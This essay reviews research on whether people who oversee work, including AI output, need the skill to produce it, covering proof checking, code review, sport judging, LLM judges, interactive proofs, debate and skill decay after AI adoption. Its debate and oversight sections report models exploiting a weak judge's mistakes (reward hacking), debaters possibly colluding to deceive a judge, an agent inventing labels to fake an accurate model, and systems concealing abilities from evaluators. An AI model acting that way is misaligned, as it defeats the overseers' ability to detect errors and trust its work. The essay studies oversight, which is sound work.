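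Wentworth and Christiano disagree most strongly about expertise. Wentworth argues that the hard part in most fields is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, and that this takes expertise whether people are producing work or judging it. A non-programmer might confirm that a program runs without thinking to ask whether anyone will be able to change it next year. Christiano thinks that even in fields without exact standards, people of ordinary ability can recognise important new ideas that they could not have come up with themselves. Both can be right, because recognising a good idea on the page is different from noticing that a necessary one is missing.

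Asking again works when the overseer can tell that she doesn't understand something. If the payroll program is too complicated to follow, the engineer can keep asking for a simpler version until she understands it. That wouldn't help with the missing bonus, because the program that leaves it out is already simple.

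## Whether people who cannot do a task find the errors in it

An overseer who sees nothing wrong with an output has no reason to ask for another, so oversight depends heavily on how many errors people notice by themselves, and on whether people who could have done the work notice more. Researchers have studied this in mathematics, programming and sport, where they can usually establish the right answer. Most of their experiments compare groups, so they test whether people who can produce the work judge it better on average. A few also describe individuals who could judge something they couldn't do.

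### Students judging proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge four short arguments for the theorem that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The students, who were taking a course on writing proofs, first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded.

One of the four arguments is a correct proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. The squares are 9k² + 6k + 1 and 9k² + 12k + 4. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so n² isn't a multiple of 3 either.

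Another argument assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one too. This proves the converse, which does not imply the theorem. With 4 in place of 3, the converse is still true but the theorem is false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A third argument goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without proving that step. The last one mixes up multiples of 3 with even numbers and contains many smaller mistakes.

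On first reading, the students got 15 of the 32 judgments right and 8 wrong, and were unsure about the other 9. Selden and Selden consider this about as good as guessing, which seems slightly harsh, since 15 of the students' 23 definite judgments were right. They did worst on the argument for the converse. Two students rejected it at first and four accepted it, and one who still accepted it at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand. In general, the students noticed misused symbols more readily than faults in an argument's structure.

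Only the two students who had proved the theorem identified this argument as a proof of the converse, as Ryle's defenders would expect. But by the end of the interviews seven of the eight students had rejected it, including at least five of the six who had not proved the theorem. They could tell that the argument failed but could not name the mistake. One of the six, whom the paper calls KC, judged one of the four arguments correctly at first and all four at the end.

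KC looks like a counterexample to the view that only people who can do the work can judge it, but she had help. The instructor kept asking the students questions, though without revealing which arguments were correct. KC had also read a correct proof by then and might have been able to write one.

Producing a proof could also mislead a student. One of the two successful students had made a false start before finding her proof. When she read the argument about even numbers, she wrongly thought it contained the same mistake she had made.

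Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians. Everyone worked alone at a screen that tracked their eye movements. The table shows how many people in each group rejected each argument.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
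|---|---|---|
| Confuses multiples of 3 with even numbers | 12 | 9 |
| Proves the converse | 12 | 7 |
| Relies on a false statement about prime numbers | 12 | 10 |
| Leaves out the main step | 7 | 14 |
| Selden and Selden's correct proof | 5 | 7 |
| Derives an integral from unstated assumptions | 6 | 7 |

In the first three rows, where the mistakes are clear, the mathematicians always rejected the arguments, while the students did so about half the time. Both groups took about the same amount of time. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines, and especially where a line needed justification from the one before. The students spent more of their time on the formulas. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the students may have recognised where a justification was needed but put less effort into finding it. If so, part of the gap between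 the groups comes from reading habits, which people might learn without proving anything themselves.

In the fourth row, surprisingly, more than three-quarters of the students rejected the argument with the missing step, but only seven of the 12 mathematicians did. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and mathematicians disagree about how much an author may leave to the reader. Because 3 is a prime number, a standard result fills the gap. Mathematicians know this result, and the five who accepted the argument may have supplied the step without objecting to its absence. If so, being able to do the work can make an error of omission harder to see. A payroll expert, for example, might read "regular rate" in a program and assume it follows the legal definition, which includes bonuses, without checking.

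Mathematicians sometimes use their own ability to prove things when they judge an argument. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians checking arguments. They sometimes constructed rigorous proofs of their own, and sometimes reasoned informally or tried examples. Trying an example requires less ability to prove things, and anyone who thought of replacing 3 with 4 could have exposed the argument for the converse.

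Mathematicians differ from first-year students in many other ways. They have read far more proofs and marked students' work, and universities selected them for their ability. Any of these differences could explain why the experts found more of the clear mistakes, and Inglis and Alcock did not test which of the students could have proved the theorems. The same problem affects almost every comparison of experts with novices, because people who have done a task for years have usually also watched, discussed and corrected other people's work.

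### Reading code and writing it

Research on programming students avoids some of this problem by comparing people with similar amounts of training. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed exam answers from students who had completed one semester. In different questions, the students had to trace code (work out by hand what it does at each step), explain in plain English what a piece of code was for, or write code. Students who did better at tracing or explaining code also tended to do better at writing it.

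In *Further evidence of a relationship between explaining, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009) found that students who could not trace code usually couldn't explain it either, and that those who wrote code reasonably well could usually trace and explain it too.

These findings suggest that people who can write code can usually read it, but they don't show that reading code requires the ability to write it. If students normally learn to read code before they can write it, there will always be some who can read it but not write it. Both skills may also depend on how hard a student worked. And the exams mostly tested whether students understood code, whereas an overseer has to notice when it is wrong. A student could correctly explain that the AI system's payroll program multiplies extra hours by half the hourly wage without knowing that this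 breaks the law.

Beginners have particular trouble with AI-written code. According to *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), students in a first programming course often misunderstood it because its style was unfamiliar, their own programming was weak, and they overestimated how likely it was to be correct. More practice at writing code would improve their programming, but reading more AI-written code could make its style familiar, and finding out how often it is wrong could correct their overestimate.

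People who can program also miss many errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true when the program reaches it, such as that the overtime premium is never negative. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

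Suppose an AI system writes 100 assertions for the payroll program and 10 are wrong. A reviewer with these success rates would accept about 5 of the 10 wrong assertions and reject about 23 of the 90 correct ones. Fewer than one in five of her rejections would be justified, and her confidence would not help her tell which ones were. The experiment shows that being able to program is not enough to judge code reliably. It had no group of non-programmers, who might have done even worse, so it does not show whether being able to program is necessary.

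Experience reading and debugging code in a particular language may matter more than the general ability to program. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a study of programmers fixing faulty code with and without AI, conjectures that people who know a programming language very well are better at separating good AI suggestions from bad ones because they have spent years reading code in that language and correcting its bugs. That experience is largely practice at judging code, although most programmers get it while also writing code.

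An engineer's record of finished work used to give employers reasonable evidence that she understood the code, but it is weaker evidence if an AI system helped her finish it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 graduate students in computer science added features to a program they didn't know, with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot considerably improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. The students who understood more switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the others.

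### Doing and watching in sport

Sport offers a better chance to separate doing from watching, because many people watch thousands of attempts at something they have never tried. Even most rugby players seldom take placed kicks at goal, since each team leaves them to one or two specialists. *Kicking in or kicking out?* (Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues, 2023) compared 35 kickers, 26 players who were not kickers and 64 people who had never played rugby. All three groups watched videos of placed kicks, each cut off a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball, and predicted whether the ball would go between the posts.

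The researchers measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often someone predicts success for kicks that succeed with how often they predict it for kicks that fail. Someone who guesses scores 0 on average. The kickers scored 0.19, the players who don't kick about 0, and the people who had never played −0.16. Someone with no bias towards either answer would get these scores by being right about 54%, 50% and 47% of the time.

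According to the paper's summary, kickers did better overall than both other groups, but only the difference between kickers and people who had never played was statistically significant. The kickers clearly beat the other players only on videos filmed from behind the kicker. In a further analysis of those videos alone, with data from 52 players, players who had taken more kicks predicted better, and the number of matches they had watched made no clear difference.

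Paolini and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that kicking experience "causally affects" accuracy. Nobody assigned players at random to become kickers, and people with a good eye for a kick may be more likely to take up the role. Kickers have also had more opportunity to see kicks from behind, since that is roughly their view when they take one. Counting the matches they have watched doesn't account for this, so the study can't separate the effect of kicking from the effect of watching.

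Basketball gives a weaker result. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, showed free throws to 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 students who did no sport. They stopped each throw at one of four points and asked whether the ball would go in. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly. When the throw was stopped at the ball's highest point, players and non-athletes were both right only slightly more than half the time. College players did better than non-athletes only when the ball was already approaching the basket, when they were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for non-athletes. By then the shooter's movements matter less than the path of the ball, which spectators can also learn to judge.

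Li and Feng contrast this with a 2008 experiment by Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues, in which basketball players predicted free throws earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had presumably watched many. Participants could also answer "I don't know". Li and Feng suggest that non-athletes chose this answer more often when they had seen little of the throw, which would have made players look better at predicting from early cues. But knowing when to say "I don't know" is useful for an overseer, so a measure that counts it as a failure may underrate cautious judges.

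Predicting a shot is also different from assessing a performance, as gymnastics judges do. Some judges can perform the exercises they score. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which Alexandra Pizzera and colleagues asked 35 judges to score videos of a vault. Judges who had performed the vault themselves looked at the gymnasts' legs more often, but did not score more accurately than those who hadn't. Judges with a higher licence scored more accurately than those with a lower one.

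Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues (2023) contradict the account by Ziv and colleagues. They write in *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* that the vault judges who could not perform the technique were less accurate. They also cite a study of balance-beam judging in which judges who could perform the skill were better at detecting errors in the angles of a gymnast's joints. Experience of doing something may help more with faults like these, which people learn to feel in their own bodies, than with the overall score. It's harder to see what the equivalent would be for a missing bonus.

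Another study that Ziv and colleagues review compared rugby referees with experienced players who had never refereed. Nine elite referees, nine trainee referees and nine players watched ten videos of scrums, in which the two packs of forwards push against each other for the ball. They chose between four decisions, such as letting play continue or awarding a penalty. The two groups of referees were right 53–58% of the time, and the players 39%, so years of playing had evidently not taught the players to referee. Some of the referees may have played too, so the study doesn't show that people can learn to judge scrums without ever being in one.

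The clearest evidence that doing something can improve judgment comes from an experiment on walking. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) describes how Antonino Casile and Martin Giese taught people an awkward walk in which the arms swing out of their normal rhythm with the legs. The learners were blindfolded so they could not watch themselves. Afterwards, they were better at recognising the walk when moving dots represented people walking. Those who had learned to do it well recognised it best.

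The learners had practised the walk without watching, so their improvement must have come from doing it. But the experiment doesn't show that doing it was necessary, because people who had spent the same time watching the walk might have learned to recognise it just as well. An employer could test this for payroll by randomly assigning trainees either to write overtime calculations or to review other people's and then be told what they had missed. After the same number of hours, both groups would look for planted faults, including omissions, in new programs. If the reviewers found as many as the writers, there would be much less reason to insist that overseers practise the work.

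### Whether people know what they have missed

A reviewer who knows that she can't find errors can hand the work to somebody else. But Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who lack a skill often don't know that they lack it. They claimed that in many fields people need the same skills to do something well as to recognise whether they, or anyone else, have done it well. If so, the least competent people will also be the least able to discover their incompetence.

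Kruger and Dunning gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done compared with others. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored better than about 12% of people but thought they had scored better than about 62%. Spinellis relies on this effect when he warns about code reviewers who overrate themselves.

Statistical critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, replied that such a pattern can appear even if poor performers have no special difficulty judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses they beat 60% of people. The bottom quarter beat about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by about 48 percentage points. The top quarter beat about 87% and underestimate themselves by about 27 points. A graph of these results would make the weakest performers look uniquely bad at judging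 themselves, even though everyone knew equally little about how they had done.

Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so their estimate of their usual ability looks too high. Kruger and Dunning replied that this could explain only part of their results. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared people's measured intelligence with their own estimates, using methods meant to avoid the problem, and found little sign that people with low scores judged themselves less accurately than others did.

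This dispute is mostly about how people rate themselves, but an overseer has to rate somebody else's work. Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked high and low scorers to grade five other people's answers. The low scorers' grades matched the true scores less closely, and the criticism about self-estimates does not explain this result.

But the grammar test itself required people to decide whether part of a sentence was correct and, if not, which of several alternatives should replace it. People who did badly were already bad at judging sentences, so we would expect them to grade badly too. The humour test also had people rate jokes rather than write them. These experiments show that someone who is poor at judging in one setting is poor at it in another, but they didn't test whether someone who writes bad sentences or unfunny jokes can recognise good ones.

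Experiments on people working with AI once offered some support for the view that a judge needs to be good at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are better at a task can tell when to overrule the AI. However, the analysis compared different tasks, not people of different skill on the same task. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2023, so overseers now more often face a system that is better than they are.

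More recent studies use longer and less clearly defined work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour with an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. If someone just passed the instructions to the agent, it invented the missing information from some of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data. For example, it might label everyone who worked more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then use working hours to predict who would leave. The model would be almost perfectly accurate on these invented labels but would give no information about who actually leaves.

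Fifteen people finished with a working model. Eleven of the models had this fault, and none of the people who made them noticed it. The fault affected 4 of the 6 models by people with more data-science expertise and 7 of the 9 by people with less, a small difference in such a small group. The only two participants who noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it were expert data scientists. This fits the view that finding such a fault takes expertise, but most of the experts missed it.

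Expertise made more difference to whether people understood what they had made. On questions about the data and the model, the experts averaged 51% and the others 22%. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the whole task to several AI agents and run out of time before reviewing the result. Two designers with little data-science experience turned in complete work and also scored zero. Participants reported their own expertise, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

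Before the task, participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating work to it. Those who were more comfortable delegating tended to be more confident in the result later, with a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. But comfort with delegating had no clear relation to how complete or sound the work was. A manager who chose the most confident person to approve an AI system's work might therefore choose the person most comfortable with AI, who may not be any better at finding its mistakes.

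The participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. They often noticed faults they could see by reading the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the software it was meant to study. But almost nobody found the faults that required comparing a statement with the evidence for it. The text discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero. Nobody noticed this, including the professional data scientists. Similarly, an overseer who reads that a payroll program "includes all pay required by law" has to compare that statement with the code to discover that the bonus is missing.

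## Whether help can make up for the missing skill

Researchers can test directly whether an AI model's ability to solve a particular problem helps it judge others' solutions, which comparing experts with novices doesn't show. They ask the model to answer a set of questions and then mark another model's answers to the same questions. These tests also show how well the model judges without help.

### AI models as unaided judges

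*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 kinds of task, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and writing. Each model answered the questions, then judged whether weaker models' answers were correct.

Solving and judging at first appeared closely linked. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, the model Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on those it got wrong.

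But this comparison is misleading, because a judge that calls every answer correct can also seem to do better on questions it can answer. If the weaker model is right on 90% of those questions and 30% of the others, the judge's marks will also be right 90% and 30% of the time. The real models also tended to call too many answers correct. On average, the share that each model called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were.

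Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving a question and judging answers to it, controlling for whether the answer being judged was correct. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Of 33 results, covering 11 models and three sets of questions, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. A model that could answer a question was only slightly better at judging other answers to it. Some of the low figures mean little, because the best models got nearly all the school mathematics right, which left few failures to compare.

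The relationship became much stronger when the researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer to compare with the one it was marking, with 22 of the 33 results above 0.5. Part of this rise is almost automatic, since a judge that relies on its own answer will tend to mark wrongly when that answer is wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, the method improved the marking only for models that could answer more than half of them correctly.

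The models are now old, and most of the questions had a single short answer, so the results are weak evidence about people. A payroll engineer can't just compare a program with her own version, because two correct programs may look different. But the experiment suggests why the expert data scientists in the last section missed faults they had the knowledge to find. A judge who can solve a problem may not use that ability when marking. An engineer could guard against this by working out a few payslips by hand before she opens the AI system's code. Someone who can't work them out must get the right answer, or a reason to reject the wrong one, from another source.

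### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a checker of limited ability questions a prover who may be far more capable and may be lying. In a well-known example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her. Her friend says one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

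If the balls differ in colour, he can always tell whether she swapped them, but otherwise he can only guess and will be right about half the time. As with the random test for matrix multiplication, each repetition halves the chance that he could get every answer right by guessing. She can therefore become almost certain of a difference she can't see, and she only has to remember whether she swapped the balls.

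*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to people who review AI output. In its main example, an AI system has written a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists everything this claim requires, including that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker. She then picks one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If she picks the requirement about a speaker called Lee, she finds that his panel starts at 10:15, before his keynote ends at 10:30, and nothing the system says can hide this overlap.

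But random checks are a slow way to find a single conflict. If one requirement in 200 fails, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, while checking the whole list would take only 200. The matrix test works much better because it catches any error at least half the time. In most workplace documents, as in the payroll program, an error affects only a few cases.

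The organiser also has to write the list herself. If she forgets that speakers need time to walk between buildings, checks based on her list won't reveal that the schedule leaves them no time for it.

### Adding an opponent

A second AI system could do the searching. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. If the schedule has a conflict, the opponent can name Lee's two sessions, and the organiser only has to compare their times. The opponent can also point out that nobody has allowed for the walk between buildings. Debate could therefore help with errors of omission, as long as the opponent identifies what is missing.

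In theory, an opponent greatly expands the range of problems a judge can settle. Mahran (2026) explains in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a judge with limited computing time can settle problems in NP by judging directly, and problems in a class called PSPACE by hearing a debate. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

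A board game shows where debate's extra power comes from. Suppose two players alternate for 20 moves, with ten choices at each move, and someone claims that the first player can always win. A written strategy would need a reply to everything the second player might do, which means covering ten billion different games. In a debate, two AI systems play against each other, and the judge watches a single game. If the claim is true, a perfect first player will win that game whatever the opponent does. The claim that a payroll program is right for every employee can be debated in the same way, as a shorter game in which the opponent picks an employee and the judge looks at that employee's payslip.

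The theory assumes that both debaters play as well as possible and that each tries to beat the other. Two AI systems that cooperated to deceive the judge could agree on a false answer. The dispute also has to end in something the judge can check, as the game does when somebody wins. A debate about whether employees will find a payslip clear may never reach such a point. Above all, the judge has to carry out the final check correctly.

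### When the judge makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect checker, although they consider one AI system answering questions, not two debating. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and c the chance that she does carry it out properly. In the worst case, every check she bungles lets the false claim through, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

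1 − c(1 − q).

If q is 0.5 and she gets 99 out of 100 checks right, the chance of a false claim passing one check is at most 0.505, barely higher than with a perfect checker. Five such checks in a row would let a false claim through at most 3.3% of the time.

Mistakes do more damage when the claim is true. In this method, one failed check ends the review, so every extra check is another chance to reject good work. An organiser who misread one comparison in 100 would complete 600 checks without a mistake only about once in 400 attempts. Doing more checks can limit her risk of accepting a bad schedule, but it would also lead her to reject nearly any good one.

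Several small checks are still sometimes better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort: multiplying the matrices herself, or running five of the random tests described earlier. They assume she would multiply correctly about 94% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. The five tests lower that limit to 3.3%, and she would still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on how hard each task is assumed to be. If multiplying the matrices were half as demanding, it would lead to fewer mistaken rejections than the tests and give almost the same protection against wrong products.

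Nobody has measured these error rates for people using this method. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with AI models in both roles. They cite a less encouraging 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, in which each human judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Judging even a small step may require some of the knowledge that went into producing it.

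### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about human judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on topics few non-experts know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and its accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

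This result is encouraging for debate, but it is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, and finished only nine points above the other group. With about a hundred people in each experiment, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also made the adviser argue for the false statement half the time, so someone who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%. The experiment shows that people couldn't tell good advice from bad, but advice from an AI system that is usually right could still be useful, since a person could score well just by accepting it.

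People had some idea of when a debate had helped them. Those who were at least 85% confident after reading one were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate first did not raise it further.

Hearing both sides had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing, so hearing the arguments may hurt a judge that can't follow them.

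*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate makes AI judges more accurate, with the aim of using their verdicts to train AI systems. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing the critic as well, rather than only the first model, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

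Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs where debate didn't help, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, where it tended to summarise what the critic said instead. The critic in that pair was also no better than the judge, so the experiment can't show how much the lack of checking mattered by itself.

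Even in the successful pairs, the judge was only about as accurate as the critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. An overseer who wants help judging a payroll program may therefore need only one good objection, such as that a particular payslip shows the wrong premium.

Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that did, with a weaker AI judge deciding which outputs to reward. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance suffered. When a critic argued against the model, the judge remained reliable throughout training. The model exploited a weaker judge faster, but an extra round of debate could make up for this. Help therefore replaced some of the judge's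 missing ability, at least when the difference between the models was modest.

The difference may not stay modest. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 10 points out of 11. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker would succeed in 51.7% of debates, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The estimates for the other games, which included finding malicious code hidden in a program, were 14% or less and fell further as the gap grew.

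The judge's general ability made a clear difference in the debates, but the debaters' ability made hardly any. Stronger debaters were no better at fooling a given judge, which is good news, but they also did not make up for a poor one. The study used models that are now well behind the best, and its judges could not read the texts that some of the questions were about, so 51.7% isn't a forecast for today's systems or for people.

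### What the judge can perceive

Mahran argues that every evaluator has a limit that more effort can't overcome. He describes a judge by the things it can't tell apart. In his example, a judge marks worked solutions but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Since the reasoning can be valid or flawed, there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only 10. A longer marking guide won't help if it still covers only the final digit.

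A second judge who also reads only the digit adds nothing, but one who reads only the reasoning lets the pair distinguish all 20 kinds. A new reviewer extends what a group can tell apart only if she can distinguish two things that nobody else in the group can. A payroll clerk who knows about bonuses could therefore add more than another copy of the same AI system.

Mahran writes mainly about tests of what AI systems can do. A system that can make more distinctions than its evaluator can behave as if it made only the evaluator's. The evaluator can therefore confirm that a system has an ability, but can't show from behaviour alone that the system lacks one.

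The colour-blind woman is only an apparent counterexample. She can confirm that the balls differ without seeing the difference, but she relies on something she can perceive, which is whether her friend's answers match her swaps. She also depends on his cooperation. If he wanted to hide the difference, he could answer at random, so his failure to tell the balls apart wouldn't prove that they are the same.

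Help with AI output works similarly. Suppose a critic tells the payroll engineer to test the program on an employee with a bonus. She runs it on the Labor Department's example and gets the wrong premium. She can now see a fault she had missed, without having to trust the critic. But if the critic reports no faults, she has nothing new to look at, and she has to trust the critic instead of the system that wrote the program. She can only go by how reliable the critic has been, like Goldman's novice choosing between experts.

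An experiment at Google DeepMind shows both effects. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by an AI model, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The study focused on sentences the assistant was unsure about, which people judged more accurately than it did. The table shows how often people were right about these sentences.

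| Help from the assistant | All these sentences | Where the assistant's verdict was right | Where its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Showing people the quotations helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because they could read the quotations and decide for themselves. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, people were right 86% of the time if the verdict was right, but did worse than people without help if it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI assistant.

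A one-round debate, in which the assistant argued for each answer, did not help either. People did about as well as those without help whether the assistant's verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored both arguments.

Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. People had improved by checking sentences rather than writing them, although accuracy may have risen because some of the weaker checkers dropped out. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were alone. Help that makes up for a beginner's lack of skill can therefore make her less accurate once she has learned to judge for herself.

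## Whether judgment fades when people stop doing the work

Suppose the payroll engineer wrote overtime calculations for ten years and now only reviews the AI system's. She judged them well at first, and her employer wants to know whether she still will in five years. Gan's model can't settle that, because Gan assumed a rate of decay instead of measuring one.

Researchers have started to measure what happens to people's skills when AI takes over part of their work. Most have tested whether people can still do a task once the AI is gone, or whether they learn a new task as well with AI as without it. The employer is asking about the ability to find faults in somebody else's output, so the results apply to the engineer only if that ability rises and falls with the ones the researchers tested.

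### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths on its lining called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp.

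Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. If the patients in the two periods were alike, about one in 17 of the later patients had adenomas that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

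Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could affect how much they found.

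The centres had also become busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this workload could have lowered the detection rate. One of the study's results fits his suggestion. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something had lowered the rate in all examinations, with or without AI.

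Critics have also objected, less convincingly, that the study's other measures did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider this hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and it is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change significantly, but the doctors found only about 50 before and 40 after, too few to reveal a fall of that size.

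The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so five doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Doctors who have had an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

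Even if the AI caused the drop, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than before. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI.

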